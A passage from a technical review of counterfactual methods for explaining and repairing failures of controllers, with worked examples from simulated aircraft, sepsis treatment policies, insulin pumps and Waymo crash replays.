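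In one pair of runs, two landers had drifted to the same point left of the pad. One fired its main engine and missed the pad, while the other fired its left engine and landed on it. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the failure. In a pair of F-16 flights from the same altitude and speed, one started with the throttle at 0.64 and the other at 0. The first climbed too steeply, overcorrected and exceeded the limit on its angle to the airflow. The researchers attribute this failure to the opening throttle decision.

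The F-16 comparison shows that success was possible from the starting point, but not that the first decision ruled it out, because the flights also differ in their later decisions. By the second step, the failing flight was at full throttle and the successful one was still at 0. To test the first decision, an investigator would have to change it alone and let the original controller make the later decisions.

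The 2025 method for stochastic systems also merges states, but each merged state has a range of failure probabilities rather than a single value. The search accepts a cause only if the lowest failure probability with it is above the highest without it. In the mountain-car example, the first simplified model merged A with two other states, giving the merged state failure probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest probability of failing through the merged state was therefore $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, less than 0.15. Splitting the merged state isolated A and raised this probability to 0.345.

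The time savings were largest for the F-16. For the largest model of each system, the faster of the two splitting rules gave:

| System | States in the model | Solver alone | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 10 s |
| F-16, reaching a target speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, reaching a target altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

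These experiments measure the search's speed. Rafieioskouei and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random instead of estimating them from noisy flights. In one altitude run, the search identified a state at 1,293 feet as the cause of the failure. From that state, the aircraft was certain to violate a safety limit, but that certainty came from the randomly drawn probabilities.

### Blaming the surroundings by degree

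Sometimes it is useful to identify which part of the situation the controller couldn't handle. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated cars that crash on tracks with obstacles. Moving an obstacle slightly might have prevented the crash, so a method that can only remove obstacles loses information.

They start from the degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that includes the variable. Their version of AC2 has no $W$, so anything one has to hold fixed becomes part of the cause. For the pump, the false reading would have responsibility 1, because changing it alone keeps glucose normal. The main controller's dose would have responsibility one half, because one also has to keep the backup inactive.

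In one of the crashes Yaacov and colleagues studied, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. They replace the count with $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest change to the scene that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. The five scores become 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36. The three obstacles with the highest scores are the ones that could reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.

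To find such a set, their algorithm estimates the scores by moving obstacles at random in 50 or 100 simulations. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, highest score first, until the car crashes in the same way, and looks for a smaller set that still causes that crash. A bad ranking slows the search but can't make the explanation wrong, because the simulator confirms that the chosen obstacles cause the crash. They tested the algorithm on 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each and 10 to 14 obstacles per crash. The distance-based scores generally led to an explanation in fewer simulations than the removal-based scores.

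In *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) instead change input signals over time. In their main example, a car's engine exceeds the limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within ten seconds. Their tool, DeCaF, finds a version of the run that stays below the limit, with the throttle changed in two intervals and the brake in one. It then infers a general condition for staying below the limit, which includes keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds.

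DeCaF aims for minimal changes, but this example doesn't look minimal. The brake change starts after 16 seconds and the second throttle change after 35, so neither can affect what happens in the first ten. Tests on three simulated vehicle systems also suggest that DeCaF's changes aren't always minimal. Ghazal and colleagues tested whether the changes were necessary by putting the changed inputs back to their old values and checking whether the failure returned. The most successful configuration fixed an average of 82% of the failing runs, but its average necessity score was only 0.55. Another configuration fixed 70% and scored 0.72.

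### Repairing a learned controller

An engineer can't move the obstacles on a real road or control the driver's foot, so a repair usually has to change the controller. If the controller is a neural network, it is hard to tell which of its thousands of parameters to change. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues) avoids this problem by looking only at which output the network gives for each input.

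One method divides a controller's possible inputs and outputs into cells and represents the controller as a table with one output cell for each input cell. The algorithm tries random tables in a simulator until one satisfies the safety property. It then moves the entries back towards their original values, step by step, while the property still holds. The entries that still differ at the end are the cause of the failure, and their new values are the repair. Moving the entries in a different order can produce a different repair.

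In a mountain-car experiment, the second stage took 1,231 simulator checks and about two and a half hours. A version that used binary search took 880 checks and under an hour and a half. Simulation took up nearly all the time.

If the random search finds nothing, Lu and colleagues report a statistical bound. For example, 3,838 failures in a row give 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the tables would work. They take this as a sign that the cause lies outside the component, which seems too strong because good controllers are rare among random tables. Suppose a repair needs the right output in 20 cells, with two choices for each. Only about one table in a million would work, so the search would almost certainly find none of them. The bound would be correct even though the controller was at fault.

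### The fewest changes that work under every model

Lu and colleagues' method assumes an exact, deterministic simulator. Lally and colleagues instead use models learned from logs. They look for the smallest set of action changes that would have achieved a target under every model compatible with the logs, allowing for both statistical and causal uncertainty. The target is a threshold on the expected total reward, which can represent a required probability of safety.

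They start from bounds on every counterfactual transition probability and work backwards through the path, keeping track of how many changes are left. One can write the calculation as

$$V_t(s,k) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \min_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{t+1}\big(s',\, k - \mathbb{1}[a \ne a_t]\big) \Big].$$

Here $V_t(s,k)$ is the highest total reward one can guarantee from state $s$ at step $t$ with at most $k$ changes left. Any action other than the recorded action $a_t$ uses up one change, so it is available only if $k$ is at least 1. The minimum is over all probabilities within the bounds. The analyst increases $k$ from 0 until the value at the start of the path reaches the target.

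An invented example shows why the worst case matters. A drone crashed after two bad decisions, and the analyst works out the probability that it would have landed safely with one or both of them changed:

| Decisions changed | One estimated model | Lowest over all compatible models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Second only | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.93 |

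With no changes, the crash happens again under every model. If the target is 0.9, changing the first decision appears to be enough under the estimated model, but only changing both is enough under all the models. If the target is 0.8, changing the second decision is enough, even though changing the first looks better under the estimated model. The target also matters in an example from Lally and colleagues, where a robot on a grid needs one changed action to avoid a fire but two to reach its goal.

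The calculated repair can include more changes than the smallest repair under the true model. This is because the calculation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, and there may be no single model in which they all occur together. The possible extra changes are a reasonable tradeoff for a guarantee.

A repair that changes few actions may not be a small change to the software. On the pump's recorded path, the main controller dosed and then the backup did nothing. Withholding the first dose and keeping the second action as recorded counts as one change. But with the first dose withheld, the real backup would have dosed, so the engineer would have to reprogram it too.

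### Why a repair needs testing on other paths

The most serious risk of a repair fitted to one accident is that it will cause others. A counterfactual uses the noise from the recorded path, but a controller can't observe that noise when it acts. If an engineer changes the controller's action in some state, the change applies every time the system reaches that state, including when the old action would have worked well.

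Suppose a patient's glucose fell dangerously low after her insulin pump gave a dose at a reading of 10 mmol/L, and the smallest repair is to give no dose in that state. The log might contain 1,000 visits to the state (these numbers are invented), of which 20 ended in a dangerously low reading and 30 in a dangerously high one. Without the dose, perhaps only 2 would have ended low, but 200 would have ended high. The repair would have protected this patient on this occasion but raised the total number of dangerous readings from 50 to 202.

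Lally and colleagues' robustness guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers every model that fits the data but only for the one recorded path. Lu and colleagues likewise check their repair from a single starting state. Ghazal and colleagues did test whether their inferred conditions carried over, by sampling new inputs that satisfied them. For the configuration that fixed the most failures, 71% of the new runs passed on average, but only 57% did for adaptive cruise control. This was a fairly easy test, because they varied only the inputs that DeCaF had changed and kept the rest of the failing run as it was.

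The engineer should therefore write the repair as a complete policy and use off-policy evaluation to estimate its failure rate over all the logs. She should check every safety property, not just the one that failed, because the pump's repair looks excellent if she counts only low readings.

The estimate can be much more precise for a small repair than for an entirely new policy, because logged paths that never reach the changed states keep an importance weight of 1. But if the old pump always dosed at a reading of 10, the engineer can't evaluate even this small repair from the log. She would need a simulator that she has reason to trust in that state, or a cautious trial, before putting the repaired policy into use.

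## Healthcare: sepsis treatment and insulin control

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Treating it requires a series of decisions about antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and intensive-care units record most of these decisions along with the patient's vital signs. Researchers have plenty of these records to learn a new treatment policy from, but they can't safely test that policy on patients. Insulin control poses the same problem, although a pump makes many of the decisions, and the most important information missing from its log is usually what the patient ate.

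### A learned policy that looked better than the doctors

Oberst and Sontag tested off-policy evaluation in a simple sepsis simulator, where they could run the new policy and compare the estimates with its actual results. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose. At every step, the doctor can turn antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off. The patient goes home when all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if at least three are out of range at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

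A discharge scores 1, a death scores −1, and a patient still in hospital after 20 steps scores 0. A policy's average score is therefore roughly the share of patients who are discharged minus the share who die.

The simulated doctors knew everything about the patient and followed the best possible policy, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned an MDP by counting transitions. They assumed that any action missing from the log in a given state would kill the patient, so the learned policy never used one. They then found the best policy for the learned MDP and estimated its score. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, with the range that covers 95% of them:

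| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual score | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on the same records | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Learned policy, importance sampling on new records | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| Learned policy, simulated in the learned MDP | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
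| Learned policy's true score | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

With glucose and diabetes hidden, the learned policy seemed to do much better than the doctors but actually did much worse. Simulation in the learned MDP gave the highest estimate and the narrowest range, which did not overlap with the range of true scores. An analyst who took the narrow range as a sign of reliability would have chosen the worst estimate.

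The estimates were far too high even when no variables were hidden, and the size of the log helps to explain why. The full simulator has 1,440 states and eight combinations of treatments, so there are 10,080 ways to depart from the doctors' usual action. A log of 1,000 patients has at most 20,000 steps, and the doctors did so on about 5% of them, or at most about 1,000 steps. At least nine-tenths of the alternatives would therefore be missing from a typical log, and many of the others would appear only once or twice.

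Assuming that actions missing from the log are fatal doesn't help with these rare actions, which can look good after a single lucky outcome. A Clopper-Pearson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%, so an interval MDP would have shown how little evidence the log contained for that choice.

Importance sampling on the original records has a similar bias, because it evaluates the policy on the same patients whose lucky outcomes influenced it. Using new records removed this bias and lowered the estimates to 0.32 and −0.04. But the ranges then covered nearly the whole scale from −1 to 1, so a single estimate was almost useless.

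Oberst and Sontag say that they can't determine how much of the error comes from confounding and how much from small samples. Comparing the two columns doesn't separate these causes either, because hiding glucose and diabetes creates confounding but also reduces the number of states from 1,440 to 144, which makes the MDP easier to learn.

### One patient, from question to verdict

Oberst and Sontag next used the Gumbel-max model to reconstruct what would have happened to each of the 1,000 recorded patients under the learned policy. On average, the counterfactual scores were about as optimistic as those from the ordinary simulation. This is expected because counterfactuals drawn from a model average out to the model's forecast.

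The individual reconstructions were more useful. Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual paths for each patient and sorted the patients by their actual outcome and their most common counterfactual outcome. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have gone home under the learned policy. A doctor can check such a claim by reading the patient's chart, which may include information that the model lacks.

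For one of these patients, the question is whether she would probably have gone home if the learned policy had treated her from the start. If her record has $T$ steps and $I$ replaces the doctors' policy with the learned one, a version of this question in PCFTL is

$$I_{@T}.P_{\ge 0.9}(\mathcal{F}_{[0,T]}\,\mathit{discharged}).$$

The five counterfactual paths match the record until step 2, when the learned policy first chooses a different treatment, and all five end with the patient's discharge. Five successes out of five show with 95% confidence only that the probability of discharge is at least 55%, which isn't enough to accept the formula. With the settings from the MiniGrid experiments, which allow a 20% chance of accepting a false formula, the sequential test needs 36 successes in a row to return "true". With both error rates at 5%, it needs 67.

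Relying on that verdict would be a mistake. The chart shows that the patient's glucose was dangerously low at several points, including steps 5, 7, 8 and 11, and that the learned policy would have stopped treatment anyway. The simulator never discharges a patient with abnormal glucose, but the learned MDP doesn't include glucose, so it classifies a patient as ready for discharge when her other three vital signs are normal.

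Oberst and Sontag explain that glucose problems are fairly rare in the simulator, so stopping treatment usually did lead to discharge when the three visible signs were normal. Confounding probably made this worse, because the doctors could see glucose and would have tended to stop treatment when it was normal. This made stopping look safer in the log than it would be under a policy that ignored glucose.

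To fix this, the analyst has to add glucose to the state and learn the model again, because neither more draws nor a different causal model for the same MDP would help. She then also needs more data. Even with every variable recorded, the policy learned from 1,000 patients scored −0.19, compared with 0.31 for the doctors (right-hand column of the table).

Reviewing the cases where the model predicts the greatest benefit can also miss patients whom the learned policy would harm. A score of 0.81 is possible only if fewer than 10% of patients die, but a true score of −0.27 means that at least 27% do. The model therefore fails to predict the deaths of at least 17% of patients. Some of them probably went home under the doctors' policy and are also predicted to go home under the learned one, so they would not be flagged as disagreements. Reviewers should also read a random sample of charts from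 patients with that combination of actual and predicted outcomes, looking for points where the learned policy would have stopped or withheld treatment.

### Planning for the worst causal model

Lally and colleagues used the same simulator but studied the choice of noise mechanism. They used exact transition probabilities and hid none of the vital signs, so their model was correct as an MDP. They also replaced the reward with one that depends on how many vital signs are out of range and runs from −1,000 when the patient dies to 1,000 when she goes home.

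For each recorded patient, they computed bounds on the counterfactual transition probabilities across all the causal models that fit the MDP and satisfy counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and that a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. They then found the policy with the highest guaranteed total reward and compared it with the best policy under the Gumbel-max model.

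Across 100 randomly sampled records, the worst-case total reward averaged 1,660 for the robust policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. The spread between records was 1,010 for the robust policy and 2,860 for the Gumbel-max policy, so for some patients the Gumbel-max policy's worst case was far below −85.

The robust policy is defined as the one with the best worst case, so it had to do best in this comparison. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows that a treatment plan optimised for one noise mechanism can do very badly under another that fits the same transition probabilities equally well.

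A fairer test compares the two policies' average performance. Lally and colleagues chose four records of different quality, sampled 200 counterfactual MDPs from within the bounds for each record, and simulated 10,000 paths in each MDP. On the best record and on one that nearly ended in catastrophe, both policies kept to the recorded treatment. On a slightly suboptimal record, the robust policy did significantly better. On the record that did end in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. An investigator who wants to know whether a death was avoidable has a record of this last kind, so the cautious, robust policy may not be the most informative one for her.

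The results for sepsis hardly depend on the two untestable conditions. The average width of the bounds was 0.138 with both conditions and 0.140 with neither. In a separate set of 100 records, dropping both conditions reduced the robust policy's average worst case only from 1,640 to 1,630. A doctor who finds counterfactual stability implausible can therefore drop that assumption here with little effect on the results. The two conditions mattered more in a grid world where the robot often slipped, reducing the average width from 0.646 to 0.552.

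The bounds are also faster to compute, because Lally and colleagues use formulas instead of sampling noise. Building the counterfactual model for one sepsis record took 688 seconds on average, compared with 2,940 for the Gumbel-max version, both with 32 processor threads. The shorter time is fast enough for reviewing a single death, but 1,000 records would take about eight days at that rate.

The bounds would not have exposed the policy that ignored glucose. They cover every noise mechanism that fits a given MDP, but they assume that no hidden confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome. A later version adds statistical uncertainty for models learned from logs but uses the same causal structure. The bounds can therefore be valid for the model and still exclude the true answer for the patient.

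### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from real records is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They divided records from the MIMIC-III intensive-care database into four-hour steps. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations, and rewarded the policy when patients survived. The AI Clinician also helped motivate Oberst and Sontag's experiment.

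They evaluated the learned policy with weighted importance sampling, including on a second database from other American hospitals. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' treatment. They reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the policy recommended.

Oberst and Sontag summarise three problems with this kind of evaluation from Gottesman and colleagues' 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare: confounding, small effective sample sizes, and the difficulty of seeing why a policy scores well.

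Confounding is a particular problem for the comparison of death rates. A recovering patient needs little fluid and no vasopressors. Her doctor gives no vasopressors, the software recommends none, and she survives. A patient who is deteriorating for reasons that the 750 states don't capture may get much larger doses than the software recommends, and she is more likely to die whatever the doctor does. Survival can therefore be higher when doctors' doses match the recommendations, even if following the recommendations would help nobody.

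Even a large database can contain too few patients who were treated as the software recommends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's treatment involves 12 decisions and that her doctor has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the software on each. Only about one patient in 4,096 would have received the recommended treatment throughout, or about four in a database of 17,000. If the policy sometimes allows other doses, more patients count toward the estimate, but those whose treatment matches the policy most closely still dominate it.

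The second database partly addresses these objections by making it less likely that the policy succeeded only by fitting chance patterns in one hospital. But doctors everywhere tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively, so both databases probably have the same confounding, and agreement between them can't rule it out. The simulated experiment shows how large the error could be, but not how large it was for the AI Clinician.

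A hospital would need a randomised trial before relying on such a policy. Counterfactual reviews are more useful before the trial, for finding and removing recommendations that doctors would consider dangerous.

### Replaying a day of glucose readings

A person with type 1 diabetes may have months of readings from a glucose sensor and an exact log of the insulin her pump delivered. An analyst can replay the record with other doses to find out whether a different pump setting would have prevented a low reading. The main difficulty is that people often forget to record what they eat.

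The analyst can infer the missing food from the readings. This is abduction, the same step as recovering the pushes on the robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, that 10 grams of carbohydrate raise it by the same amount, and that both act within an hour. Any rise that the insulin doesn't explain then counts as food:

| Hour | Glucose at start | Insulin (units) | Expected at end without food | Recorded at end | Inferred food | New insulin (units) | Replayed at end |
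|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 g | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 20 g | 0.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 g | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 g | 0.5 | 5 |

In the record, the patient apparently ate a snack in the second hour, the pump responded with a large dose, and her glucose fell to 3. With the new setting and the same snack, it would have fallen only to 5. If *low* means below 4, the formula $I_{@4}.P_{\ge 1}(\mathcal{G}_{[0,4]}\neg \mathit{low})$ is true in this model.

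The replay fits the record perfectly, but it would do so with almost any assumption about the insulin. If one unit actually lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, the analyst infers 5, 22.5, 10 and 5 grams of food instead. The recorded readings come out exactly the same, but the replayed glucose at the end is 6. In general, with $s$ for the effect of one unit,

$$\text{replayed glucose} = \text{recorded glucose} + s \times \text{insulin withheld so far}.$$

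The inferred food cancels out, so the counterfactual in this simple model depends entirely on $s$. A good fit to the record provides no evidence about $s$.

The analyst should therefore work out which values of $s$ would change the verdict. Here the new setting withholds one unit in total, so it prevents the low reading if $s$ is at least 1. Any value below 2 would mean negative amounts of food in three of the four hours. If food were the only thing missing from the log, $s$ could not be that low and the verdict would hold. But exercise can lower glucose too, so a negative amount might be an unrecorded walk. For a setting that gives more insulin, the analyst has to check whether the patient would stay safe if $s$ were higher than she assumed.

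Real insulin and food act over several hours, so the analyst has to infer when the patient ate as well as how much. Sensor errors also distort the inferred amounts. In the example, a single reading 0.5 mmol/L too high adds 2.5 grams of food in one hour and removes 2.5 grams in the next. Smoothing the inferred food reduces these errors, but it can spread a real snack over too long a period.

The replay also shouldn't copy food that the patient ate only because her glucose was low. In this example, the snack can reasonably stay because the new doses begin after it. But if she drank juice after her glucose fell to 3, she wouldn't have needed it at 5. Adding a rule for when she treats a low reading solves this. The rule also prevents the replay of a more aggressive setting from showing a long low that she would have treated.

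Measuring the error of such a replay directly requires knowing what would have happened with the other doses, which a real patient's data can't show. A simulator can run the same virtual patient with the same meals under both settings. The analyst can then hide the meals, replay the first run with the second setting's doses, and compare the result with the second run. The simulator should use a different glucose model from the replay, or the test will miss errors in the replay's model. The analyst should also report how many low readings the replay missed, because an average error of 1 mmol/L matters much more at a reading of 4 than at 12.

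### Getting a changed algorithm approved

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that uses AI, it can instead ask the agency to authorise certain future changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. The guidance recommends that a plan include:

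- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, which must keep the device within its intended use.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the algorithm where necessary, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- **An impact assessment.** This covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

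If the FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer follows it, the planned changes don't need a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one.

An insulin-pump manufacturer could use replays in the evaluation part of its protocol. Suppose it wants permission to adjust how strongly the pump responds to a rising reading. It could specify the range of permitted settings and require that, in replays of a fixed set of records, no setting increases the number of low readings for any plausible value of $s$. It should set a similar limit for high readings.

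A replay of old records would be weak evidence that a newly learned controller is safe if it doses in situations where the old one never did. Patients may also respond to the new controller by eating differently or overriding it more often. For a change that large, the manufacturer would need a clinical study.

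## Transport: cars and aircraft

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) comes upon an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The driver takes 1.0 second to react, brakes hard, and hits the obstacle at 10.95 m/s. An investigator wants to know whether an automatic braking system that reacts in 0.5 seconds would have prevented the crash.

The car covered 20 metres before the driver braked, which left 20 metres for braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ over a distance $d$ slows from $v_0$ to $v$, where $v^2 = v_0^2 - 2bd$. The record therefore gives

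$$b = \frac{20^2 - 10.95^2}{2 \times 20} = 7\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

In the replay, the car covers 10 metres before it brakes and another $20^2/(2 \times 7) = 28.6$ metres while braking. It stops after 38.6 metres, 1.4 metres short of the obstacle.

The replay changes only the reaction time. It keeps the car's initial speed, the obstacle's position and the braking rate, which depends on the tyres, the road surface and how hard the driver pressed the pedal. Since the car now starts braking 10 metres earlier, the replay also assumes the road had the same grip there.

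The verdict is uncertain because it depends on the driver's reaction time, which an investigator rarely knows to a tenth of a second. If the driver reacted in 0.9 seconds, the car had 22 metres for braking, and the same impact speed implies a braking rate of 6.4 m/s². At that rate, the car would still have hit the obstacle at about 4 m/s with the automatic system. The verdict changes from "prevented" to "not prevented" when the recorded reaction time falls below 0.95 seconds.

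### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

The robotaxi company Waymo has replayed real crashes in a similar way. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) replaced the human drivers with the Waymo Driver, the company's automated driving system. They started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's taxis run, and obtained usable records for 92.

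They replaced only the drivers of cars and other light vehicles, and only on roads that Waymo had mapped and that had a speed limit of 45 mph or less. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, the cars' own data recorders. The firm didn't know that Waymo would use the reconstructions or for what purpose.

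The researchers distinguished two roles. The initiator made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light or turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder had to deal with it. They replaced one driver at a time, ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result:

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
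| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the simulated car.

The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of safety. These simulations test whether the software repeats human mistakes, which a system designed to stop at red lights and stay in its lane should avoid. They can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because people drove all the cars in the sample. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a widely deployed automated fleet might have a different set of crashes.

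The responder results are more informative, but they cover only 39 cases. If we treat these as a random sample of such conflicts, 32 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 66% to 92%.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) summarised the study by claiming that the system avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which no other vehicle hit it from behind. "Mitigated" covers both large and small reductions in severity. In one case, the car's impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk from 48% to 37%.

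These replays also differ from the braking example because the researchers shifted the Waymo Driver's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither took avoiding action. Without this shift, a Waymo Driver that replaced a speeding driver would have reached the junction later, because it obeys the speed limit, and might never have met the other car. If the original driver had run a red light, the researchers set the timing with the light artificially green, then turned it back to red for the test.

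The replays therefore show whether the Waymo Driver would have avoided a crash if it had met the same conflict. They don't show whether this crash would have happened if the Waymo Driver had been driving that day, since it might have arrived a few seconds later and never met the conflict. Excluding such chance differences is better for rating the software, but it means the replays don't establish whether the victim would have survived, which a family might want to know.

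### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

The sample includes only fatal crashes, so the original drivers' success rate is 0%, and almost any competent driver would do better on a rerun. The sample also leaves out conflicts that people survived but the software might not have. Testing the software and a reference driver on the same conflicts is fairer.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, made this comparison with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). It represents a sober driver who is always looking in the right direction. They point out that no human is so consistent.

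| | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 conflicts | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The 16 conflicts seem to come from the 39 responder cases in the 2021 study. The Waymo Driver avoided a collision in 20 of those cases without braking or steering sharply, and other vehicles hit it from behind in 3 more. It avoided a collision in 12 of the remaining 16. The results published in 2026 may therefore describe software from early 2021.

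They suggest that the software responded at least as well as a very attentive person, and report that it reduced injury risk compared with the model in every event. That can't be true where both avoided the crash, but if it means that the software never did worse, the difference in prevented collisions comes from two conflicts. Waymo employees designed the model and ran the simulations in the company's simulator, so outsiders can't easily check either.

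Some conflicts are unavoidable. In the braking example, even a driver with no reaction time would need 28.6 metres to stop, so braking alone could not prevent a collision with an obstacle that appeared 25 metres ahead. *XMind* (2026) cites work by Nishiyama and colleagues that uses counterfactual simulation to separate avoidable failures of a driving system from unavoidable ones. Engineers can use this to identify which failures they could fix by changing how the car responds, although approaching more slowly might have prevented some of the others too.

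### When new software changes the benchmark

Waymo also uses the reference driver when it updates its software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes testing a new release on over 13,000 scenarios. The release was more cautious than the previous one, slowing down in some situations where the old software would have passed, but it had more simulated collisions. There was only one more scenario in which the software and the reference driver each had a collision, and the release met Waymo's acceptance criteria, so the company did no further testing.

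A weakness of this reasoning is that a software update can make the test harder for both the software and the reference driver. As Waymo explains in *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, its page on the NIEON comparison, the reference driver is given the software's behaviour before the conflict, which isolates the emergency response.

Suppose a new release approached the obstacle in the braking example at 22 m/s instead of 20. Even with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it would need 45.6 metres to stop, so it would crash where the old release stopped in time. A reference driver with the same reaction time and approach speed would crash too, so the new release would look no worse than the old one when compared with that driver. A company should therefore report the change in the number of collisions as well as the comparison with the reference driver, and test both releases from the same starting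 situations.

### How close an ordinary drive came to a crash

Most records of a new release contain no serious crashes to replay. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, proposed a measure that also works for uneventful drives. Their counterfactual safety margin is the smallest deviation from normal behaviour that could have caused a collision. They find it by simulating other road users who misbehave by increasing amounts.

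Suppose two automated cars each follow another vehicle at 20 m/s. The first keeps a gap of 15 metres and the second a gap of 10. Both react in 0.5 seconds and brake at 7 m/s², so both need 38.6 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead brakes at rate $b$, it stops after $200/b$ metres. The first car hits it only if

$$15 + \frac{200}{b} < 38.6,$$

which means that $b$ is above about 8.5 m/s², close to the limit of good tyres on a dry road. For the second car, the limit is 7 m/s², an ordinary emergency stop. If drivers normally brake at 3 m/s², the margins are 5.5 and 4. Neither car has crashed, but the second depends more on the good behaviour of the driver ahead.

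In simulations, Zanardi and colleagues found that the margin reflected both the quality of the driving policy and the difficulty of the surroundings. A regulator or insurer can use the method without access to the car's software by calculating the margin for the worst and best ways the car might respond, though the range can be wide. To convert a margin into a crash rate, an analyst also needs to know how often drivers brake that hard.

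*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) presents FutureRisk, which rates a completed drive from 0 to 1 by how close it came to an unsafe interaction and how long it stayed near one. Unlike a record of "no collision", this score distinguishes a near miss from a wide one. FutureRisk rates what happened, whereas the safety margin depends on what others might have done. *SafeShift* (2023) combines the two ideas by scoring a recorded scene both as it happened and with what-if alternatives.

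To calculate a margin, an analyst has to decide whose behaviour to change. *CounterScene* (2026) automates this choice by looking for the road user whose recorded behaviour did most to keep the scene safe, such as a driver who slowed down at a crossing just in time. It then changes that behaviour to create a dangerous test. Someone who barely interacts with the car would have to drive absurdly to cause a crash. Because the tests are designed to be dangerous, the share that end in a crash is not an estimate of the risk on the road.

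### What other road users would have done

The main weakness of traffic replays is that they don't capture how people react to each other. If the car being tested brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind would probably brake earlier too, but the replay still shows her braking at the original time.

Suppose that in the braking example another car was following 23.5 metres behind, also at 20 m/s. Its driver braked 0.7 seconds after the first driver did, also at 7 m/s². The first car stopped dead when it hit the obstacle, and the second stopped about a metre short of it. Replaying the crash with the faster automatic braking gives different results depending on what the analyst holds fixed about the second driver:

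| Held fixed | Second car starts braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her recorded path | 1.7 s after the obstacle appears | Hits the first car at 2.6 m/s |
| Her delay after the car ahead brakes | 1.2 s after the obstacle appears | Stops 9.5 m behind it |

Holding the following driver's recorded path fixed makes the automatic system seem to prevent the crash in front but cause one behind. Holding her reaction time fixed instead removes both crashes. Fixed reaction time is the better assumption if she braked because she saw the brake lights. If she was braking for the obstacle itself, her recorded path may be right and the rear-end collision could be real. The recording of her car's movement doesn't show which she was reacting to.

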